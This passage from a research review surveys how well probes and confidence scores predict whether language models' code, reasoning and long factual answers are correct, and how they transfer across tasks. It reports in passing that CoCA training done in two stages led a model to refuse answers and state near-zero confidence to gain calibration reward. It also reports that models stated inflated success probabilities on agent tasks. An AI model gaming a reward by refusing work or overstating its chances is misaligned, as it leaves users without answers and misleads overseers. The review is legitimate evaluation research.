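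They also trained probes on the hidden states from when the model wrote the program, and compared them with the probe used so far, which reads the model as it reviews the program. One read the last token of the code. Another read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUROCs for probes trained and tested in the same language were:

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
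|---|---|---|---|---|
| While reviewing the program | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe that had seen only the problem did as well as the one that had seen the program, so a high pooled AUROC is almost no guide to the quality of a particular program. For gpt-oss, seeing the program helped a great deal, and within-problem AUROC was well above chance. Most of that advantage disappeared when the language changed, and within-problem AUROC fell to about 0.6 for both gpt-oss probes that had seen the program.

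*Generalized Correctness Models*, the study by Xiao and colleagues described earlier, tested a predictor on factual questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. It predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly with an AUROC of 0.857 when given the whole response and 0.735 when given only the question. The answer helped because the predictor could compare it with facts it had already learned. A predictor that reads a program has to work out what the program does, which may be harder. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that choosing the right token position helped more than using a more complex probe, and that hidden states gave good ranking and calibration only in favourable settings.

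In tests by Campos and colleagues, EigenScore, a measure of agreement between samples, was no better than averaged confidence at predicting whether at least half of a model's programs for a problem would pass. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of the sampled programs spread out. Its result may be surprising if the predictors mostly recognise problems, since it also gives one score per problem. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.504, compared with 0.877 for averaged confidence. Its AUROC on BigCodeBench was higher, at 0.658, but still no better than that of confidence. Hidden states may differ between two correct programs because the programs take different approaches. Zhou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing outputs instead.

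### A prediction before the first line of code

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether success could be predicted from the problem alone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, solved 40% of 444 LiveCodeBench problems on its first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the problems.

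Longer problem statements tend to describe harder problems, so the probe might have been measuring length. A predictor using only the prompt's token count had an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each of the 2,560 dimensions of the hidden state and retrained the probe. Its AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

Length is just one sign of difficulty, though. LiveCodeBench labels its problems as easy, medium or hard, and the study didn't test how well these labels alone would predict success. If a model solved 80% of easy problems, 40% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, and there were equal numbers of each, the label alone would have an AUROC of 0.82. The probe may therefore be detecting little more than a problem's difficulty label. That would still be useful for routing hard problems to a stronger model, but the probe might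 not work on other kinds of programming. Di Cicco trained and tested it on the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### Reading only the part that decides the verdict

Two of the six predictors in the study by Campos and colleagues use a causal method designed to keep working under distribution shift. An ordinary probe can pick up anything in the hidden state that correlates with correctness. The causal method tries to isolate the part that determines the verdict, on the theory that this part will work the same way on new data. It had transferred well in earlier work on natural-language tasks.

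The method starts with two programs, called the base and the source, and runs the model on each of them. It replaces part of the base's hidden state with the corresponding part of the source's and lets the model finish its answer:

$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

The replacement changes the base's hidden state only along the six directions that the matrix $R$ picks out. Training adjusts $R$ until the model gives the base program the verdict it gave the source. For example, if the model had accepted the source and rejected the base, a successful replacement makes it accept the base. Campos and colleagues trained $R$ only on programs whose correctness the model had judged accurately.

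Two methods use the six directions. Counterfactual simulation inserts a program's values into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce that program's verdict. The value probe fits a small classifier to the six values without intervening. For the verdict target, its score is $|p-\tfrac12|$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability of "Yes". A verdict that the six values clearly indicate should be more reliable than a borderline one.

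When the programming language changed, the two causal methods, the value probe and counterfactual simulation, each predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were correct with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. The value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021), and unlike counterfactual simulation, it needs no extra runs of the model. Reading six arbitrary directions gave AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain came from finding the right directions.

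The advantage was limited to this case. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead under language shift, and for program correctness, neither beat the best ordinary method on either model. When Qwen3-Coder's predictors were moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, the value probe's AUROC for verdicts fell from 0.740 to 0.485. When they were moved from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the probe scored 0.695, compared with 0.669 for confidence, which required no training.

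The gpt-oss results also expose a gap in the theory, because values that determine whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" can contain little information about whether that answer is right. In some layers, replacing the six values changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet predictors based on those values had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. Values from two earlier layers controlled the verdict far less reliably but transferred better.

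### Between questions and code

There is little direct evidence on whether trust predictors transfer between question answering and code, and two papers that test predictors on both are easy to misread. Xiao and colleagues used MMLU, TriviaQA and Spider, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query. Their only test of transfer between datasets was from MMLU to TriviaQA, as described earlier. For Spider, they trained new correctness models on Spider answers and tested them on other Spider answers.

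The method also works on database queries if it gets examples of them. For queries written by Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) without training had an AUROC of 0.891 and an ECE of 0.352. A correctness model trained on that model's queries had an AUROC of 0.901 and an ECE of 0.028, so training mainly improved calibration. A version trained on queries from six models reached an AUROC of 0.929. The labels came from comparing each query with a reference query rather than running it, so a valid query could be marked wrong because it was written differently.

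Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, tested transfer between kinds of task. Their method, CoCA, trains a language model to state its confidence before it answers. For each training problem, the model produces a group of responses, each with a stated confidence $s$ followed by an answer. The reward for the confidence is $-(s-\hat p)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the group's answers that are right, so it is highest when $s = \hat p$. The tokens of the answer get a separate reward for being right. Li and colleagues trained confidence and accuracy together because, when they trained confidence after accuracy, the model began giving well-calibrated but useless responses, in which it refused to answer and stated a confidence near zero.

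They trained on mathematics and tested on code and facts, then trained on code and tested on mathematics and facts. The code tests were HumanEval and MBPP, and the factual tests were SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They compared CoCA with a probe and with an assessor, a second language model that predicts success from the question. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Predictor | Trained on | AUROC on code | ECE on code | AUROC on facts | ECE on facts |
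|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| CoCA | Code | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Probe | Mathematics | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Probe | Code | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Assessor | Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Assessor | Code | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

CoCA ranked code problems about equally well whether it was trained on mathematics or code, though it was better calibrated after training on code. The probe trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.71 on code, where about 77% of the answers were right, so it must have given most problems a score close to zero. The trivia-trained P(IK) was also too pessimistic on unfamiliar tasks. Training the probe on code did not improve its ranking of code problems, perhaps because the training problems came from a different collection than HumanEval and MBPP.

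When moved from code to short factual questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.51 and CoCA had one of 0.76. CoCA's result is the strongest evidence in these studies that a confidence score can work on both kinds of task. But CoCA changes the language model itself, so it doesn't help someone who wants to add a predictor to a model already in use. All three methods score a problem before the model answers it, so none can distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem.

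Of the experiments discussed so far, only the one from 2022 trained on factual questions and tested on code, which is the direction that matters for a predictor validated on factual questions. Li and colleagues trained on code and tested on factual questions. Their results can't replace a test in the other direction, because even between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench the program probe lost 0.03 one way and 0.15 the other, compared with probes trained on the target benchmark.

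## Predicting whether multi-step reasoning ends in a right answer

Apart from the 2022 experiment, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer from short factual questions to reasoning. They trained question-only probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets. The probes ranked most factual questions well but barely beat guessing on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

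### From trivia to word problems

The study used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of the question, once over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and once over the rest ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The probe's direction is the difference $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$, and a question with hidden state $h$ gets the score

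$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score is not a probability, so the main results cover only ranking.

Three of the test sets each ask for one kind of fact: the year a notable person was born, the country a city is in, or the country that won an Olympic event. A fourth consists of sums such as 531 times 955. These are the AUROCs of the trivia-trained directions:

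| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
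| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The hidden states contributed information that the wording of the question did not. A classifier that used only a text embedding of the question had a slightly higher average AUROC than the hidden-state classifier on TriviaQA (0.81 against 0.78), but a much lower one on cities (0.68 against 0.84).

The study also sorted questions into "will be right" and "will be wrong", using a cut-off chosen on the training data. This cut-off often failed to transfer even where the ranking did. For Ministral on cities, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 but a sorting accuracy of 0.50, apparently no better than chance, while a direction and cut-off fitted on cities reached an accuracy of 0.77. Nearly all the city questions must have fallen on the same side of the trivia cut-off. A few marked city answers would be enough to correct the cut-off,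 but someone who had validated the probe only on trivia wouldn't know it needed correcting.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probes failed on GSM8K because factual and arithmetic correctness lie along different directions. But the trivia directions ranked sums well, and sums are also arithmetic. As with P(IK), large numbers may have made the harder sums easy to identify.

GSM8K also tested only silent reasoning here, because the solved examples in the prompt gave a question and a boxed number with no working. The models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. The failure can't be entirely due to this prompt, because P(IK) had an AUROC of only 0.62 on GSM8K when the model did write out its reasoning.

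Training on 48,540 trivia questions gave the same performance as training on about 2,560, and the GSM8K results stayed near chance throughout. The choice of layer mattered more. Using the layer that worked best for GSM8K raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.63 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.60 to 0.68 for Qwen, but finding that layer requires GSM8K answers already marked right or wrong.

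The GSM8K questions contain some useful information. Directions trained on GSM8K had a sorting accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72 if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The trivia directions averaged 0.78 on trivia and 0.56 on GSM8K. By this estimate, about a quarter of the drop came from GSM8K being harder to predict, and the rest came from training on trivia instead of GSM8K.

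A likelier explanation is that the trivia direction mostly measures familiarity. Among the birth years Mistral got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest. A word problem about Natalia selling clips to her friends mentions nothing obscure, and its difficulty comes from the number of steps, which a measure of familiarity would miss. Probes trained on facts can still transfer to mathematics. The next section describes probes that were trained on long factual answers and worked on MATH, a set of competition problems.

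### Reading the answers inside a trace

A reasoning model writes a long trace before its final answer, and often reaches an answer, rechecks it and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers are correct.

A program first splits each reasoning trace into paragraphs at blank lines and starts a new chunk whenever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". If a model arrives at 42, writes "Wait", recalculates and gets 40, the trace has two chunks with different answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracts each chunk's answer and compares it with the reference answer. The program merges any chunk without an answer into a neighbour that has one. The probe reads the last-layer hidden state at each chunk's final token.

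When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, ECE was at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. They tested transfer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. AIME is a harder set of competition problems than MATH, and KnowLogic consists of multiple-choice logic puzzles. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
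|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | – |

The probes ranked answers nearly as well, and stayed nearly as well calibrated, when moved between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, the MATH-trained probe still ranked answers almost as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was 0.28 instead of 0.10. A lower rate of correct answers would produce this pattern, so recalibrating on some marked AIME answers would probably remove much of the calibration error. Recalibration would help the GSM8K-trained probe less, since its AUROC also fell by 0.11.

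Probes transferred between logic and mathematics failed differently in each direction. The logic-trained probe still ranked mathematics answers fairly well, but its probabilities were far off. The GSM8K-trained probe ranked answers to logic puzzles barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56), although its ECE was only 0.10. All these probes were trained on reasoning traces, so the results don't show how a trivia-trained probe would do.

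The probe could often predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, it classified 79% of answers correctly at the end of a chunk, and about 65% when given only the first tenth of the chunk. A similar probe did much worse on the final answers of an ordinary Llama model that doesn't produce long traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens a model's ability to check itself. The traces may also contain more evidence, since a number is more likely to be right if two attempts reach it.

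### Ten training datasets and six test datasets

A larger test of transfer gave much lower scores. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RMCB, a collection of 347,496 traces from six reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The predictors were trained on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including GSM8K, medical exams and logic puzzles, and tested on six others: MATH, FinQA (company accounts), MedMCQA (medical exams), LegalBench, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

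Khanmohammadi and colleagues cut the traces into chunks the same way, but with a longer list of phrases such as "hold on" and "on second thought". The number of chunks depends heavily on how a model writes. On the test questions, Magistral Small averaged 5 chunks and EXAONE Deep averaged 23, so a chunk is not the same unit of reasoning in different models.

These are averages over all six models and test datasets:

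| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own assessment after answering | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe adapted from Zhang and colleagues | Hidden states of single chunks | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token statistics | Token probabilities, summarised by chunk | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Convolutional network | Hidden states of all chunks in order | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Graph network | Hidden states of chunks linked in a chain | 0.659 | 0.154 |
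| Text encoder | The prompt and trace as plain text | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text encoder with chunks | The same text, marked up by chunk | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The text encoder with chunks has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the best. Results varied by about 0.03 from model to model, so for practical purposes this method came first on both measures. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration because another method has the best AUROC, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

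More surprisingly, a small text encoder with 17 million parameters and without access to the reasoning model's hidden states did slightly better than every method that uses them. The more complicated hidden-state methods also did no better than the simple ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that chunk-level hidden states may not contain enough information. But all the trained predictors learned from the same ten datasets, and none was trained on the test datasets for comparison. We therefore can't tell how much of the low AUROC comes from hard-to-predict answers and how much from poor transfer.

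Problems with the data probably explain some of it. On MedMCQA, all six models got between 23% and 29% of the answers right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Yet Qwen3-14B got 83% on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. The MedMCQA reference answers may therefore be faulty, in which case no predictor could do better than 0.5 there. If so, an average of 0.672 over six datasets means about 0.71 over the other five. Faulty answers would also have inflated the ECE.

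Magistral Small scored 4% on MATH, while the other five models scored between 84% and 94%. All traces had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Magistral also ran with a strong penalty on repeated words. Almost three-quarters of its MATH chunks contained no result, so many of its "wrong" answers were probably unfinished.

The change in base rates probably also raised the ECE. Qwen3-8B was right on 83% of the training questions and 68% of the test questions. Its accuracy changed more within subjects, such as from 66% to 37% between the two finance datasets. RMCB does show that a predictor trained on a broad mix of reasoning tasks can still be weak on new ones, but 0.672 is not a reliable upper limit on what hidden states can reveal.

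### Errors that come after the score

As noted earlier, a question-only score is the same whatever the model goes on to write. To describe what such a score misses in a long trace, let $V_t$ be the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from what it has written after $t$ steps. Before the first step this is $V_0$, the best score anyone can give from the question alone. It equals the average of $V_t$ over all the attempts the model might make:

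$$V_0=\mathbb{E}[V_t\mid\text{problem}].$$

In the earlier example of ten steps that are each 95% reliable, the question-only score is 0.60 whether an attempt is going well or has just gone wrong. A predictor that uses the trace can in principle detect a sharp drop in $V_t$.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes do notice. They used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. To estimate $V_t$, they stopped each wrong trace at many points, let the model continue from there several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They treated the answer as out of reach at a given point if the success rate was at most 10% there and at every later point they checked. This gave three kinds of failure:

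- **Capability gap.** The answer was out of reach from the start.
- **Fatal step.** The answer was within reach until some step partway through, and then no longer.
- **Near miss.** The answer was within reach all along, but this attempt went wrong.

Capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong traces. Trying again may well fix a near miss or a fatal step, but a capability gap probably requires a stronger model.

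A probe trained on whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, and its probabilities were well calibrated. But for the larger model, it scored 81% of the traces with a fatal step and 47% of the near misses at 0.5 or higher. It missed capability gaps about as often as fatal steps.

A well-calibrated predictor can still miss most errors when most answers are right. Suppose a predictor scores 900 traces at 0.85 and 100 at 0.35, and both scores are exactly calibrated. The first group then contains 135 wrong traces and the second contains 65, so a cut-off of 0.5 misses 135 of the 200 errors.

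The probe gave higher scores to traces with a fatal step than to near misses, which is odd because the near misses were closer to success. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, reversed this order using the same hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues compared random pairs of one fatal-step trace and one near miss. The first probe scored the fatal-step trace higher in 76% of pairs, and the second in 40%. The probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

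Finding the fatal step was harder. Fatal steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through a trace, so a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length does reasonably well. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the fatal step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, though averaging five such probes beat it in one of two versions. For the larger model, the researchers tested only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule every time.

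The labels may be part of the problem, because each estimate of $V_t$ came from only 4 to 16 continuations. For about half of the traces, the probe also read the final step's hidden state from too early a position. Repeated continuation finds the step better but takes more compute. A search using this method came within two steps of the labelled position 80% of the time, checking an average of 6.6 points per trace with at least four continuations at each. The search had an advantage, however, because it used the same success rates that defined the labels.

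As in RMCB, a classifier that used only the text was a strong baseline. It used eleven features of the trace, such as how often the model backtracked, and had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Much of the information the probe used may therefore have been available in the text. Subhnil and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of problem, and a cue such as backtracking may not mean the same thing in another subject.

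### Confidence during agent tasks

An agent task is a longer kind of multi-step problem in which a model takes actions, such as editing files or running tests, and sees the results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the probability that they would succeed. The models stated these probabilities without being trained to do so, and no probe was used to produce them.

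In the simplest experiment, the models predicted their success on 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except in the Claude family, where ranking improved and overconfidence fell.

In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine coding jobs in a row, earning one dollar for each success and losing one dollar for each failure. The models could succeed at half of the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The results of earlier jobs stayed in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the jobs, and its profits rose, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and made roughly nothing.

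Sonnet did not get better at telling easy jobs from hard ones during this experiment. It began to profit from that ability once it became more cautious, because a model that accepts every job makes no use of it. The models' choices were broadly sensible given the probabilities they stated, but they lost money because those probabilities were too high.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their probability of success after every action on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a real fault in a software project. Only four models gave probabilities that ranked their successes above their failures significantly better after they submitted their work than after their first action. Barkan and colleagues had expected confidence to become more accurate during a task, since a model gets more information about how its work is going.

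All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which improved the ranking. It then rose slowly on the failing tasks too, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current models may behave differently. Still, a score that draws on far more evidence than the question alone can be less accurate than a question-only score.

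Instead of looking harder at the current attempt, one can look at how similar attempts turned out. *Confidence Comes from Experience*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes a method called XConf that does this. It keeps a record of a model's past tasks, each with the model's stated confidence, the graded result and a short lesson that the model wrote afterwards. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 past tasks that are most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates how many of them succeeded. It then shows the model these past cases and asks for a revised probability. The final score is the average of the two numbers:

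$$\text{confidence}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}y_j+r\right),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if past task $j$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $r$ is the revised probability. If a model says 0.9 on a kind of task where it succeeds six times in ten, the first term pulls the score down towards 0.6.

The researchers tested XConf with four models on nine benchmarks in reasoning, code, image questions and agent tasks. They compared it with a score based on agreement between ten sampled answers, but only on the six benchmarks without agents, since running an agent ten times per task is impractical. In 23 of these 24 comparisons, XConf's AUROC was at least as high as the agreement score's, and its ECE was much lower. XConf needs one answer and a short extra prompt instead of ten full answers.

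On agent tasks, dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest scores raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 8.9 points, because the highest success rate in the study's agent benchmarks was 80%, which would rise to 88.9% if every dropped attempt were a failure.

XConf gets these results by using graded examples from the target task, so it largely avoids the problem of transfer rather than solving it. Using records from another dataset or another model usually worsened calibration only slightly, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes. The search also returns 50 past tasks even if none resembles the new one. If the record contained only trivia, the first half of the score for a coding task would be roughly the model's success rate on trivia questions where it had stated a similar confidence.

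## Detecting false statements in long factual answers

Unlike most reasoning traces, a long factual answer has no final answer that a single score can describe. Suppose a model writes in a biography, "Wout Weghorst, born in Enschede in 1992, scored twice against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup." The year and the goals are right, but Weghorst was born in Borne. A single score for the whole biography doesn't show the reader which detail to check.

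It is also unclear what the single score should predict. If one false claim makes a response wrong, almost every long response is wrong, as in the earlier example of thirty claims that are each 90% reliable. If the score predicts the share of true claims, a biography with a wrong middle name and one with a wrong cause of death can both score 0.95.

### Marking one claim at a time

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) established the usual way to grade the factual accuracy of long text. A language model splits the text into short claims, a search finds evidence for each one, and a model checks whether the evidence supports it. The sentence about Weghorst would become three claims: that he was born in Enschede, that he was born in 1992, and that he scored twice against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. FActScore then calculates the share of claims that the evidence supports, here two out of three.

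Checking a long answer claim by claim is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) notes that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), a large study of scientific answers, left out claim-level methods partly for this reason. In that study's trials, splitting answers into claims often produced tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant ones.

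Splitting text into claims also rewrites it. The claim "Weghorst was born in Enschede" appears nowhere in the original sentence, so it is unclear which tokens are false, and training a probe to score tokens requires that information. Obeso and colleagues therefore mark the exact position of each entity (names, places, dates, quantities and citations) in the original text.

### Labels from a model with web search

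To get long, checkable answers, Obeso and colleagues used more than 20,000 prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then extracted the entities from each answer, looked them up and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". An entity had to be correct in its sentence, so "Enschede" would be labelled "not supported" if it was the wrong city there, even though the city exists. The labelling model occasionally returned passages that were not in the answer, so the researchers discarded any that didn't match the answer word for word.

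Statements marked "insufficient information" were counted as false, so a true detail that is hard to find online can get the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to detect obscure details rather than false ones.

Some false statements contain only real entities, such as a false claim that a real senator blocked a real treaty. In such cases the labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase. This was probably uncommon, because the median marked passage was only five tokens long.

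To measure the labelling errors, Obeso and colleagues had a model reword 100 Wikipedia passages and plant 904 factual errors in them. The labelling model found 729 of the errors (80.6%). It also flagged as errors 15.8% of the entities it marked in the unchanged text. In a separate check, a person looked up 50 entities and agreed with 84% of the labels.

These error rates matter more when false entities are rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are false. At the measured rates, the labelling model would correctly flag about 161 of those and wrongly flag about 126 of the 800 true ones, so 44% of its "false" labels would be mistaken. Real answers may also be harder to check than reworded Wikipedia text.

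Random labelling errors would make a good probe look worse than it is. But the same model labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score higher by learning that model's systematic errors, such as a tendency to mark obscure facts as false. Switching to test labels from Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01, which is mildly reassuring, although two models from one company may well make similar mistakes.

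### A score for every token

The probe is the linear kind described earlier, applied to every token instead of once per answer. For each token $i$, it takes the hidden state from a layer near the end of the model and gives the probability $p_i$ that the token belongs to a false entity. A trust score would be $1-p_i$. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. The model already computes these hidden states as it writes, so the probe can flag a false entity as soon as it appears.

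Training has to deal with the fact that an error may sit in one token of a marked passage. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and it makes little sense to teach the probe that "born" is false. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i}w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{s}\ell\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr),$$

where $y$ is 1 for false and 0 otherwise, and $\ell(y,p)$ is $-\log p$ if $y=1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ if $y=0$. The left-hand sum covers every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside entities. The right-hand sum covers each entity $s$ and uses only its highest-scoring token. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe begins with a label for every token and ends by needing just one high score in each false entity.

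Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model's layers. This version detects more errors but changes the language model. With the settings used for the main results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 70.9% to 67.4%, and a judging model preferred the changed model's responses to the original's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities removed this damage and lowered the AUROC by only 0.004.

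The main probes trained on about 25,000 labelled responses, both long answers and TriviaQA answers, from five models. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Predictor | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long, medical) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.651 | 0.714 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.782 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.719 | 0.654 | 0.852 |
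| Linear probe | 0.918 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.845 |
| LoRA probe | 0.965 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.885 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It needs no training and beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on long text was only 0.742. This is probably because long text leaves the model more freedom. Many names could truthfully follow "She also worked with", so a low probability or a wide spread is only weak evidence of an error. Semantic entropy has the same difficulty, because Obeso and colleagues computed it by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity.

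The TriviaQA column slightly overstates how well every method performs. The researchers sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the doubtful cases.

Both probes did as well on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that was not in the training data, as they did on LongFact. They therefore worked for a new subject when the task was still to answer a question at length.

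### From short answers to long ones, and back

Labelling a trivia answer takes much less work than labelling a page of text, so it would help if probes trained on trivia also worked on long text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some probes only on TriviaQA and others only on LongFact, at several training-set sizes with three runs each, and tested every probe on both datasets.

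Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. The gap was larger on long answers, where the probes trained on short answers did worse. More training data improved them, but they stayed about 0.10 behind the probes trained on long answers at every training set size.

A gap of 0.10 is enough to remove a trained probe's advantage over the lowest token probability, which needs no training and scored 0.76 on LongFact. If the probes trained on long answers scored about 0.85 there, as the main linear probe did, those trained on trivia scored about 0.75.

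The experiment doesn't show that length alone causes the gap. A long answer contains many labelled entities and a trivia answer only one, so the same number of long answers provides more training data. The labelling methods also differed. A judging model compared the trivia answers with reference answers, while Claude checked the long ones by web search. Finally, the filtered trivia questions contained no borderline cases, while long answers presumably contain many.

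In a smaller study, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) also found that ranking carried over from long answers to short ones. They trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B on labels from the same project. On TriviaQA, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.83 but caught only 17% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With roughly bell-shaped scores, a probe with that AUROC would normally catch about 53%. A small neural network in place of the linear probe caught 69%. The study is weak evidence because its accuracy figures are identical to its AUROCs, which suggests a mistake, and because Llama had written the TriviaQA answers that the Qwen probe scored.

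A probe can still work almost as well on another model's text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with LoRA probes on five models, and AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that on a model's own text. The probes therefore seem to detect mostly whether the model reading a statement represents it as wrong, rather than a sign of uncertainty found only in the model that wrote it. The earlier finding that Qwen could predict Llama's mistakes better than Llama itself supports this interpretation. One expensive set of labels can therefore be used for probes on several models.

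### Mathematics without entities

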